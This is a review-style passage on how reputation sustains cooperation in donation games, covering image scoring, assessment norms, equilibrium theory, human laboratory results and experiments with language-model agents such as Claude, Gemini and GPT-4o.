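# Reputation among language-model agents in repeated donation games

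## The donation game and how reputation can sustain cooperation

The donation game is a model of cooperation between strangers. One player, the donor, may pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. The recipient makes no decision. Partners change every round, so a donor cannot expect the recipient to return the gift, and any reward must come from a third player who has learned of the donation. A player's reputation is what others believe about that player based on past behavior. Biologists and economists have used the game since the late 1990s to study when reputation is enough to keep people giving.

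Since 2024, researchers have also run the game with agents built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) did so in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* because they expected such agents to act for many different people and companies and to deal with one another on their own. Agents in a group may keep giving because they are responding to each partner's record, protecting their own, or giving to everyone regardless of record. The theory of the game helps distinguish these explanations because it specifies who has a reason to give to whom.

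### One round and many rounds

Suppose that giving costs the donor 2 francs and brings the recipient 4. In a single round, the donor is 2 francs better off refusing, whoever the recipient is and whatever the other players do, so a donor who cares only about money refuses.

When every player is donor once and recipient once, each gains 2 francs if all give and nothing if all refuse. A lone refuser in a group of givers gains 4 francs, while a lone giver in a group of refusers loses 2. Every gift adds b − c to the group's wealth, but each donor would be better off keeping c.

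### Direct and indirect reciprocity

The usual solution is for the same players to meet repeatedly. Under direct reciprocity, a player helps someone because that same person has helped, or will help, in return. The best-known such strategy, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Direct reciprocity can sustain giving only if the chance of meeting the same partner again exceeds c/b, which is one half in the example. Experimenters who want to study reputation rule out direct reciprocity by never pairing the same two players twice.

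Indirect reciprocity works through third parties and has two forms. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) describes the upstream form as paying a kindness forward, in which a player who has received help then helps somebody else. In the downstream form, a player helps those with a reputation for helping and expects this to attract help from others later.

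The two fare differently when some players never give. Upstream reciprocators look only at their own experience, so they give to these refusers as readily as to anyone else. Dubey and Chakraborty show that in a population of these two types, both receive the same gifts on average but only the reciprocators give, so refusers earn more at every mix and take over. Downstream reciprocators can stop refusers from taking over because they recognise players with a bad name and give them nothing. The term "indirect reciprocity" on its own usually means the downstream form.

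### Image scoring and the player who helps everyone

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gave downstream reciprocity its standard mathematical form. Each player has an image score that starts at zero, rises by one with each gift and falls by one with each refusal, regardless of who the recipient is. Each player also has a threshold k, and gives if the recipient's score is at least k. The possible strategies therefore include always giving (very low k) and never giving (very high k). In one simulation, 100 players with random thresholds met in 125 random pairings per generation, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, and left offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations, every player had k = 0, which means giving to anyone whose refusals do not outnumber their gifts.

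How much do donors need to know for this to work? Nowak and Sigmund answered with a smaller model that has only two scores, good for players who gave on their last turn as donor and bad for players who refused. Some players never give. The rest are discriminators, who give unless they know that the recipient's score is bad. Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. Among discriminators, a refusal saves c now and puts the next gift at risk whenever the next donor knows about it, an expected loss of qb. Cooperation can be stable only if

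qb > c.

With b = 4 and c = 2, donors must know the scores of more than half the people they meet. The game must also last more than (qb + c)/(qb − c) rounds on average, so that players with bad scores have time to lose donations because of them. That threshold is three rounds if donors know every score and five if q is 0.75. Even then, refusers win unless discriminators start with a minimum share of the population.

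When information spreads by observation, cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each decision, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Players also need to consider other people's scores as well as their own. When they looked only at their own score before deciding, fewer than 0.1% of encounters ended in a gift, compared with 55% to 80% when they weighed both scores.

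Image scoring is vulnerable to unconditional helpers, who help everybody. In a group without refusers, unconditional helpers and discriminators behave alike and earn the same, so the number of unconditional helpers drifts by chance. Vallinder and Hughes call unconditional helpers second-order free riders because they leave it to others to turn refusers away. If discriminators fall below a critical share, refusers can return and exploit the unconditional helpers. In a long game, that share is close to c/(qb), or half the population in the example when donors know every score. In their longer simulations, Nowak and Sigmund saw endless cycles in which discriminators displaced refusers, unconditional helpers spread among the discriminators, and refusers returned.

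### Judging a refusal

Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a known refuser loses a point, just as if the recipient had been generous, and may then be refused help. Mistakes make this worse, because one accidental refusal can lead to a series of others. In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors, but that a "standing" strategy, which excuses refusals to help people who deserved to be refused, can. The standing strategy requires more information, because an observer has to know something about the recipient as well as what the donor did.

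An assessment rule determines whether an act makes the donor's reputation good or bad. The following table shows the donor's new reputation under four rules common in the literature, as described in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020).

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
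|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

All four norms give the same result when the recipient is good. They differ when a donor with a good reputation refuses a recipient with a bad one. Under image scoring the donor becomes bad, because any refusal counts against the donor. Under simple standing the donor stays good, because the recipient had no claim to help. Under stern judging the donor also stays good, but would have become bad by helping. Under shunning the donor becomes bad whether they help or refuse.

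Ordinary people don't seem to follow any of these norms. Yamamoto and colleagues asked three groups of 200 participants in Japan to rate donors in short scenarios, such as a restaurant worker who declines to cover a shift for a colleague who often skips work. Ratings of the justified refusal clustered in the middle of the scale. The ratings would have had two peaks if half the participants had used image scoring and half had used simple standing.

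The rule for judging donors strongly affects how much cooperation survives. As a baseline for comparing the rules that language models apply, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, simulated populations of 100 in which b was five times c and everyone agreed on each member's reputation. Cooperation reached about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Shunning does worst because meeting a bad recipient gives the donor a bad reputation whatever the donor does, so bad reputations spread.

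That ranking depends on shared opinions. When players held private views that could conflict, a rule close to stern judging produced almost no cooperation, while a rule close to image scoring kept a moderate level. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the donor, so one mistake leads to others. An image scorer needs to know only what the donor did.

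Ohtsuki and Iwasa, two Japanese theorists, searched a larger set of rules, in which the verdict and the donor's decision may also depend on the donor's own previous reputation. Donor and recipient can each be good or bad, which makes four pairings. A complete norm fixes what the donor should do in each pairing (four choices) and how observers should judge each of two acts in each pairing (eight more), so there are 2¹², or 4,096, candidates. Eight of these keep cooperation close to complete and resist invasion by any rare alternative way of acting, and they have become known as the "leading eight". Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what they share:

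- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor may refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
- A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good again.

The eight differ only in how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient and in how they treat encounters between two bad players. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, because those two give a bad reputation to a good donor who justifiably refuses to help a bad recipient.

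Glynatsi and colleagues also calculated the long-run value of a good reputation. If donors help recipients with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones, and the rule for assigning reputations ignores the donor's own past reputation, this value is exactly b, the benefit of receiving one extra donation. Giving is then worthwhile if the increase in the donor's chance of being judged good, multiplied by b, exceeds c.

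Image scoring fails this test because a gift to a bad recipient earns the donor as much credit as a gift to a good one. Donors who gain by helping good recipients therefore also gain by helping bad ones, and nobody has a reason to carry out the refusals on which the system relies. Under simple standing and stern judging, a gift to a bad recipient earns no more credit than a refusal, so donors lose no credit by refusing. The test also shows how much error a group can tolerate. If observers reach the wrong verdict with probability μ, the improvement from giving to a good recipient shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2μ. With b = 4 and c = 2, giving stops being worthwhile once observers are wrong a quarter of the time.

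### When self-interested players have a reason to give

In evolutionary models, successful strategies multiply. Experiments with language models more often give each agent a goal, such as maximising its own total payoff, and the matching theory examines whether giving is rational for players with that goal. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, restate that theory for a donation game in which a donor in one round is a recipient in the next, always with a new partner. Players value a payoff one round later at γ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The solution concept is subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy, whatever has happened so far.

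Take first a game without end in which everyone sees every act. Suppose that all players give as long as nobody has ever refused, and that after the first refusal nobody gives again. A donor who gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after, and so on:

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets 0 now and in every later round. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c, or equivalently when the discount factor γ is at least c/b. With b = 4 and c = 2, the threshold is 0.5. The stream of gifts is worth about 8.4 francs to the donor at γ = 0.9, but its value is slightly negative at γ = 0.4. Zhu and colleagues prove that the same threshold applies when players see only public reports by recipients, as long as the reports are truthful.

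The proof relies on the threat that a single refusal by anyone will end all giving for good. This keeps the mathematics short because nobody has to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. However, the result establishes only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. In a real group, where members sometimes make mistakes, this rule would soon end cooperation.

A known last round eliminates the cooperative equilibrium. If everyone knows that the game has twelve rounds, a donor in round twelve refuses to give because refusing can't affect any later round. Players in round eleven can foresee that a good record won't earn them a donation in round twelve, so they refuse too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Universal refusal is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if every player can see all past actions.

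When players cannot foresee the last round, the chance of another round weights future payoffs much as a discount factor does. For this reason, Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents the number of rounds. Zhu and colleagues still class that experiment as a finite-horizon game, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. Backward induction requires a known number of rounds, so it does not strictly apply here, although the agents were told in the rules that there would be a final round.

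Secrecy removes the incentive to give, just as a known ending does. If only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, and the two never meet again, then the donor's future income V is the same after a gift as after a refusal. Giving yields −c + γV and refusing yields γV, so refusing is always better by c. Zhu and colleagues assume here that other players respond only to public information. This excludes chains in which a player who has been refused then refuses the next partner, and so on until the player who started the chain is refused. An endless game without repeat meetings also requires an unlimited supply of partners, which no experiment has.

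Universal refusal remains an equilibrium even with an open horizon and fully public actions. If nobody else will ever give, whatever a player's record, a gift costs c and earns nothing in return. Above the threshold, cooperation and universal refusal are therefore both possible, and theory does not determine which one a group will reach.

### Human players in the laboratory

People use reputation in this game, but more crudely than theory recommends. Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, found that players gave more often to those who had been generous to others. According to Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, the players were eight groups of ten Swiss students who used pseudonyms and knew that direct reciprocity was impossible. Each donation cost the giver 2 francs and provided 4 to the recipient.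 In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got none. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, then tested image scoring against standing in 23 groups of seven, each with one member secretly instructed always to refuse. Under the standing rule, refusing to give to this person was justified, but players who did so were penalised almost as often as image scoring predicts. These players seem to have expected the penalty, since they compensated by being more generous to everyone else. Milinski suggests that standing requires too much information. To judge whether a refusal was justified, one must know whether the recipient's own earlier refusals were justified, and so on back through the history of play. One missing observation can make that judgement impossible, whereas an image score of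 +15 is still useful when a few observations are missing.

Milinski also reviews evidence that people give partly for the sake of their reputations. In one experiment, players alternated between a donation game and a public goods game, in which each player could pay into a common pot that the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Contributions to the pot stayed high until the experimenters announced that there would be no more donation rounds, then collapsed. In another experiment, each player had two pseudonyms and contributed much more to the pot under the one that carried over to the donation game.

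### What a language-model agent is in such a game

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. To make an agent for the donation game, researchers write a prompt with the rules, a goal, a record of the partner's past actions and a request for a decision. Another program then extracts the decision from the model's answer. The money exists only as numbers in the text, and the agent's memory of earlier rounds consists of whatever the researchers' program copies into the next prompt.

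Vallinder and Hughes ran their experiment over several generations of agents. Each agent was told that it started with 10 units, that a recipient would get twice what a donor gave up, and that its goal was to have as many units as possible after the final round. It first wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. Each later prompt repeated that sentence and added the partner's name, both players' holdings and a short record of earlier donations. In one such record, the partner had given 60% of its units to a second agent in the previous round, the second agent had given 50% to a third the round before, and the third had earlier given 50% to a fourth. A donor needs this second-order information to judge whether a partner's refusal was justified. Vallinder and Hughes kept the record short because the models they tried could not use a full history. The agent then chose any amount to give. The cost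 c was whatever it gave up, and because the recipient got twice that amount, c/b was always one half.

Zhu and colleagues asked the agent to choose "cooperate" or "defect" and briefly justify its choice. In the prompt, they describe the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, define each of these words in terms of the agent's own expected payoff, and give the discount factor and whether the game has a fixed length. They don't instruct the agent to cooperate or keep track of reputations. They do instruct it to consider whether deviating now would raise its total payoff, which steers the model towards the kind of calculation set out above. In one condition they add that the recipient will publish a message about the donor's act for all future agents to see, and in the other they add that nobody else will ever learn of it.

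## Whether a cooperative norm emerges over generations

When records are visible and nobody knows which round is the last, a group can settle on giving or on universal refusal. Vallinder and Hughes examined which outcome language-model agents reach when successful agents pass their strategies on to newcomers. All agents in a group ran on the same 2024 model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Over ten generations, Claude agents usually became more generous and GPT-4o agents usually became less generous, while Gemini agents showed no steady trend.

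A cooperative norm is a shared practice of rewarding helpers and withholding help from those who refuse without cause. Agents who give to everybody also grow rich together, so more giving alone does not show that a norm has emerged. To distinguish the two, one has to look at whom the agents gave to and how refusers fared.

### Twelve agents, ten generations

Each generation had 12 agents. Before playing, every agent wrote a one-sentence strategy. The agents played 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. Vallinder and Hughes then kept the six richest and added six new agents, which read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies by modifying the survivors'. All 12 started again with 10 units each. Each model went through this process five times.

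The design has the three ingredients of evolution: strategies vary because a model's output is partly random, new agents inherit ideas from survivors, and only the richer half of each generation continues to the next. Vallinder and Hughes treat the break between generations as an idealised version of users seeing their agents do badly and switching to new ones.

Agents that receive in the last round have an advantage. If everyone always gives half, last-round recipients finish with 577 units and last-round donors with 211. The researchers therefore ran the game twice in each generation, so that every agent was a last-round recipient once, and selected agents by their average score across the two runs.

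They also write that no agent ever met a former partner, but their other rules make this impossible over 12 rounds. Because roles alternate, the six agents who give in odd rounds meet only the six who give in even rounds. Each agent therefore has six possible partners, and some pairs must have met again. These repeat meetings left little room for direct reciprocity, because the prompt included a donor's own history with the recipient only if the two had met in the previous round.

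One of the published donation prompts is for agent 2_4, in round 4 of the third generation. Its strategy is to start with a moderate gift and then give more or less depending on how generous the recipient and the recipient's last partner have been. It has 74 units. The recipient, 1_3, has 56 units and the record described earlier, which starts with its own gift of 60%. 2_4 has to reason briefly step by step and then state how many units it will give. If it gave half, it would drop to 37 units and 1_3 would rise to 130. In round 5, 2_4 would be a recipient, and its new donor would see that it gave 50% to an agent that had given 60%.

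An agent's record starts with its latest gift, so each gift can directly influence what the giver receives only in the next round.

### How small differences in giving become large differences in score

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the agents' average holdings after the final round. To see what this measures, suppose that every donor gives the same fraction f of its holdings. Let D be a donor's holdings at the start of a round and R a recipient's. After the gift, the donor has (1 − f)D and the recipient has R + 2fD. They then swap roles, so the next round starts with

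D′ = R + 2fD and R′ = (1 − f)D.

Combining the two equations gives a rule for donors' holdings from round to round:

Dₜ₊₁ = 2fDₜ + (1 − f)Dₜ₋₁.

Holdings that follow this rule soon grow by a nearly constant factor λ per round. That factor satisfies λ² = 2fλ + (1 − f), so

λ = f + √(f² − f + 1).

The table gives the results for a game of 12 rounds in which everyone starts with 10 units.

| Share that every donor gives | Growth factor per round | Average final holdings |
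|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 6% | 1.03 | 14 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 37 |
| 44% | 1.31 | 238 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 394 |
| 54% | 1.41 | 554 |
| 75% | 1.65 | 3,483 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 30,720 |

Because growth compounds, the same increase in giving adds far more to the score when gifts are already large. Raising everyone's gifts from nothing to 10% adds about 9 units to the average, while raising them from 90% to 100% adds about 17,700. Going from 44% to 54% more than doubles the score. Compounding also makes an average over several runs depend mostly on the best run.

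The gaps between models therefore look larger in final scores than in the share of resources donated. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview with Vallinder and Hughes, the host puts Claude's final scores at 3,000 to 5,000 and Gemini's at a few hundred, and says GPT-4o's showed close to zero growth. If all agents in a group gave the same share of their resources, these scores would correspond to donations of 73% to 79% for Claude and between 40% and 50% for Gemini. Claude's scores were still at most a sixth of the possible maximum.

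The score measures how much agents give but not their reasons for giving. Its formula does not include reputation, so a group that gives 75% to everyone scores the same as a group that gives 75% only to partners with good records, as long as everyone has a good record.

### Rising, flat and falling generosity

Claude's gifts rose substantially in only three of the five runs. The average first-generation gift was 50%, 53% and 54% in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs some minimum of initial generosity to escape mutual refusal. The results fit that idea, but there were only five runs, and if first gifts had no influence, the two failures would still have the two lowest values one time in ten. More runs could have tested the idea cheaply, at about $10 per Claude run.

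Several Gemini runs improved for a few generations and then collapsed. All five GPT-4o runs declined, though by very few units because these groups started with so little. In the best run of each model, the average share given rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. If the Claude figure is a relative increase, nine increases would take a group from 54% to about 79%, which is consistent with the final scores.

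The strategies changed too. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to give 40% at first and then the average of the gifts on the recipient's record, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. A Claude agent in the tenth generation planned to give 62% at first. After that, it would take a weighted average of the recorded gifts, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own gift, add 19 percentage points, and cap the result at 89%. It had a separate formula for recipients who had given less than 24%.

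GPT-4o strategies also gained detail, but became more cautious. An agent from the first generation started with 20%, gave more to recipients who had given over half, and never went below 10%. One from the tenth generation started with 6%, added 7 points if anyone on the record had given more than 50%, subtracted 4 if anyone had given less than 25%, and stayed between 6% and 42%. Gemini's strategies rarely contained numbers and changed the least. They mainly added forgiveness and gave less weight to the recipient's previous partner.

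A group made up entirely of copies of the later Claude strategy would give 62% in round one, 81% in round two and 89% from round three on. A group of copies of the later GPT-4o strategy would give 6% in every round, and each agent would finish with about 14 units. Both strategies respond to the partner's record, but the GPT-4o agents start so low that none would ever reach the 25% record they require before giving more.

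Changing the size of the benefit made little difference. When Vallinder and Hughes multiplied gifts by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, Claude still improved, Gemini still changed little and GPT-4o still declined. The cost-benefit ratio c/b falls from 0.67 to 0.33 across that range, so agents weighing a gift against its future reward should have found giving much more attractive at the higher multiplier.

Prompts had more effect, at least on how much agents gave. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that explicit instructions to cooperate worked well, but hints that cooperation would be repaid did surprisingly little for GPT-4o. Assigning every agent the same personality profile, chosen to favour cooperation, made GPT-4o agents give considerably more. But none of these changes made GPT-4o become more cooperative from one generation to the next, and Vallinder thought the same was true of Gemini.

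### Three explanations for Claude's rise

A group with a cooperative norm should give more to helpers than to refusers, enough that agents gain nothing by refusing. It should also excuse a donor who refuses to give to a known refuser. Only one of the three explanations Vallinder and Hughes offer for Claude's results requires such a norm.

The simplest explanation is that Claude agents began with larger gifts and other agents matched them, which kept gifts large throughout the game. Claude's first gifts were larger than GPT-4o's but only slightly larger than Gemini's, and cooperation among Gemini agents did not grow. Large first gifts show generosity, which could help a norm become established but is not evidence of one.

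Another possibility is that generous agents were more likely to survive. This would be good evidence for a norm, because a gift always leaves the giver poorer at first, and givers can come out ahead only if others treat them better or if they are lucky. Survivors had been more generous than the agents who dropped out in six generations of the best Claude run and two generations of the best GPT-4o run. The effect is quite weak, as Vallinder and Hughes say, since a fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten throws 38% of the time.

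Luck in pairings may have greatly weakened selection. Because wealth compounds, the last gifts are by far the largest. If everyone gives half, a last-round recipient gets almost three quarters of its final holdings from a single donor, so its survival depends heavily on how rich that donor is.

The remaining explanation is that newcomers' strategies were biased. When Claude rewrote the survivors' strategies, the new versions were often more generous than the originals, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Such a bias would shift the whole group in one direction even if generous agents had no advantage. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out, and they say a proper test would compare newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population.

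Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how large such a bias could be. They gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When an agent went bankrupt, the model replaced its prompt with a varied copy of a successful agent's. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control condition, the researchers removed agents at random and copied random survivors, so success had no influence on whose prompt spread. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, that increase was not statistically significant, but it was about half the size of the increase under selection. The same control in the donation game, which would discard six agents at random and hide the scores from newcomers, is needed to tell how much of Claude's rise came from selection.

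### What the strategies do to a refuser

The published strategies allow a more direct test. The Claude strategy responds to reputation, but too weakly to protect a group from an agent who never gives. If a large group follows this strategy from the first generation, everyone gives 40%. When one agent who never gives is added, its record shows its own refusal and two gifts of 40% by others. These three decisions average 27%, so each donor gives the refuser 27%. The refuser keeps all of it and ends the game about 30% richer than the others.

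Under the strategy from the tenth generation, the members give one another 89% and give the refuser 25%, and the refuser ends with slightly more than half as much as the others. If the group had given 89% to everyone regardless of record, the refuser would have ended with twice as much as the others. By the tenth generation, at least one Claude agent had a strategy that was generous but would also make refusal unprofitable if the others shared it.

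But the strategy, like image scoring, also penalizes justified refusals. If a donor follows it and gives a refuser only 25%, that 25% goes on the donor's own record, next to the refuser's zero. The next donor applies the same formula and gives the first donor about 42%, instead of the 89% it would have given if the first donor had treated the refuser generously. By punishing the refuser, the first donor keeps an extra 64% of its own holdings but then receives less, by an amount equal to 94% of the next donor's holdings, and the next donor is usually richer. Every member would therefore do better to leave the punishing to somebody else.

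The paper's two other Claude strategies from the tenth generation have no clause for justified refusals. Both count a low gift by the recipient's previous partner against the recipient, whatever the recipient did in response. All three strategies give at least 20% to someone who has just given nothing.

Vallinder and Hughes describe Claude agents as using second-order information to punish free riders in increasingly intricate ways. They included the longer record so that such a norm could develop. When donors saw only the recipient's own last gift, Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's occasional improvement disappeared. As they point out, the extra information could help donors recognise a justified refusal, or it could just give them a better idea of how much agents in the group usually give. The averaging formulas suggest the second explanation. So do preliminary experiments that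 Hughes described to The Cognitive Revolution, in which Claude seemed to punish agents equally whether they had refused to give out of selfishness or to punish someone.

### Paying to punish

In another version of the game, a donor could spend x units to take 2x away from the recipient. Human groups often cooperate more when they have this option. When the models had it, Claude's average scores rose further and more of its runs improved, Gemini's scores fell sharply, and GPT-4o's hardly changed.

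Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Gemini's frequent punishment explains its losses, because the group lost three units for every unit a punisher spent.

Claude's gains are harder to explain. Five runs of ten generations, with two games per generation, contain 7,200 encounters, so a rate of 0.06% means about four punishments in total, too few to have disciplined many refusers. The threat alone may have been enough, since the prompt included a reminder to agents that others might punish them too. More of these runs may also have happened to start well, given how much Claude's results varied without punishment. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use costly punishment, but their results show only that it did better when punishment was available.

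The penalties a model chooses also affect whether cooperation spreads. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents followed assigned strategies for cooperating and punishing, and could switch to strategies that earned more. The population moved to full cooperation when the researchers set high penalties, but when the model chose the penalties, it set them too low and reluctant cooperators took over.

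### The last round and the richest half

Zhu and colleagues' objection that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a finite game depends on agents knowing which round is the last. These agents did not know, as their strategies show. One Claude agent planned to raise its gifts until round 15 and lower them afterwards, but the game ended after round 12. Another planned to give 7 points more in the final 14% of rounds, although it could not know when those would begin. An agent reasoning backwards from the last round would instead plan to give less at the end.

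Still, the objection raises a good question about why the agents gave. Zhu and colleagues ran games with a known end and found almost no cooperation when agents could not exchange messages about one another. When they could, reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering, still mostly refused, but some chat models, which answer directly, often gave even though it was against their interests. The three models in the generational experiment are all chat models, so they may have given more from a general inclination to cooperate than because they expected a reward. Hiding the number of rounds does not settle which explanation is right.

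The survival rule creates another difficulty. The prompt tells agents to maximise their own units, but also that the best-performing half will survive. These goals can conflict because survival depends on being richer than others. If everyone's holdings double, the same six agents survive, so the wealth that cooperation creates doesn't help anyone survive, and a gift makes a competitor richer.

The strength of this effect depends on the number of agents. Suppose an agent compares itself with the average of the other 11. Giving x units lowers its own holdings by x and raises that average by 2x/11, for a relative loss of 13x/11. When another agent gives it x units, it gains 2x and the average of the others falls by x/11, for a relative gain of 23x/11. The effective cost-benefit ratio is therefore 13/23, about 0.57, compared with 0.50 for an agent that cares only about its own total. Selection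 thus makes cooperation slightly harder with 12 agents, and would make it pointless with two, because the ratio would be 1.

Continuing to the next game gives survivors no reason to protect their reputations in the last round, because each new game begins without records.

### Mixed groups and newer models

Vallinder also tried a mixed group, with four agents from each of the three models in the first generation and two from each among the newcomers in every later generation. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this group scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o alone and that its scores declined a little over time. He thinks the GPT-4o agents at first profited from the others' generosity, and the others then learned to give less. He expected one or two GPT-4o agents to do badly in an established Claude group, but had not tested this.

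The closest follow-ups with models from 2025 and 2026 also change the game. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, and each earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and turned them into code. Groups of 12 agents started with four of each type, and types that earned more spread until only one type was left.

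With the plainest prompt, 53% of runs with GPT-5.4 Mini and 49% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with only cooperative agents, compared with 33% expected by chance. When the prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategies, GPT-5.4 Mini reached 70%, the highest figure for any model. Zúñiga Bolívar contrasts this with GPT-4o's last place in the donation game and suggests that newer models may have different inclinations from older ones.

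The game itself is a more likely reason. For comparison, Zúñiga Bolívar includes results from an earlier study that gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same prisoner's dilemma test. With the plainest prompt, those older models scored 53% and 49%, the same as their successors. So GPT-4o was already as cooperative as Claude in this game when it was far behind in the donation game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for 1,000 rounds and can reward or punish each other directly, so neither needs to know how the other treated anyone else.

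Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used games without individual records, so players knew how many others had cooperated in the last round but not which ones. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write both selfish and group-minded strategies for three group dilemmas. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more.

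In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the population ended up poor. One of the games, a public goods game with a doubled pot like the one in Milinski's review, shows why. A player who pays in one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. With no records, the other players cannot make up the difference by rewarding contributors, so copying the highest earners spreads selfishness. Willis and colleagues note that reputation is harder to use in games with many players than in the two-player donation game.

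## Whether agents respond to a partner's record

Reputation can keep agents giving only if donors treat partners with good records better than partners with bad ones. Reputation sensitivity is the rate at which an agent cooperates with partners of good reputation minus the rate for partners of bad reputation. Two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how sensitive agents are. Small open models responded strongly to a stranger's reputation in single encounters, but larger models cooperated rather little over many rounds when they could rely only on their partners' records.

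### Sensitivity, generosity and personal experience

An agent that cooperates with 90% of its partners regardless of their records has a sensitivity of zero, while a far less generous agent that cooperates with half of its good partners and none of its bad ones has a sensitivity of 0.5. Average payoffs cannot distinguish generosity from sensitivity, so Claude's rising scores in the generational experiment left open whether its agents were responding to their partners' records.

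A response to reputation must also concern how the partner treated others. An agent that refuses a partner who once refused it is practising direct reciprocity. If it instead refuses its next partner because an earlier one refused it, it is showing upstream reciprocity, but passing on unkindness rather than kindness. In a long game these reactions are hard to tell apart from sensitivity to reputation, because an agent among partners with bad records has usually been treated badly itself.

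The choice of game also affects what an agent can learn from a partner's record. In the donation game, the record shows only what the recipient has done before. In the prisoner's dilemma, which most recent studies use, both players choose, so the agent can also use the record to predict its partner's next move. An agent that tries to match that move will cooperate more with partners who have good records, even if it isn't trying to reward good conduct.

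An early study of GPT-4, Leng and Yuan's *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (2023), did not distinguish all of these. Leng and Yuan adapted laboratory experiments designed for people. They asked the model to imagine being a participant and to reason before choosing, but did not tell it to care only about its own payoff. They concluded that GPT-4 engaged in indirect reciprocity, and Vallinder and Hughes cite the study as evidence of both the upstream and the downstream form. But Leng and Yuan describe downstream reciprocity as helping others to improve one's own reputation, which is a concern for one's own record, not a response to a partner's. They also found that GPT-4 retaliated readily against uncooperative behavior but rewarded cooperation less than people do. Newer models show a similar pattern.

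### A single round with a stranger

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) isolated the response to reputation by having agents play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. Players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Before choosing, the agent saw the partner's public score, from −5 to +5, and a list of recent moves that added up to it. Each cooperation counted as +1 and each defection as −1. A score of +3, for example, came with four cooperations and one defection. Jung and colleagues spread 1,000 trials about evenly over the 11 possible scores. They counted +3 and above as a high reputation and −3 and below as low.

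Jung and colleagues tested five small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B are instruction-tuned chat models. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models. The reasoning models' cooperation rate was 0.532 higher with high-reputation partners than with low-reputation ones, and the chat models' rate was 0.372 higher.

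Self-interest cannot explain these gaps. In a single round, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so a selfish agent has slightly more reason to defect against a partner with a good record. In half of the trials, Jung and colleagues told the agent that its own move would go on its public record. This gave the agent a reason to cooperate but no reason to prefer good partners, since cooperating raised its score by one point whoever the partner was. The models were either rewarding good conduct or cooperating with partners they expected to cooperate, and the design does not distinguish the two.

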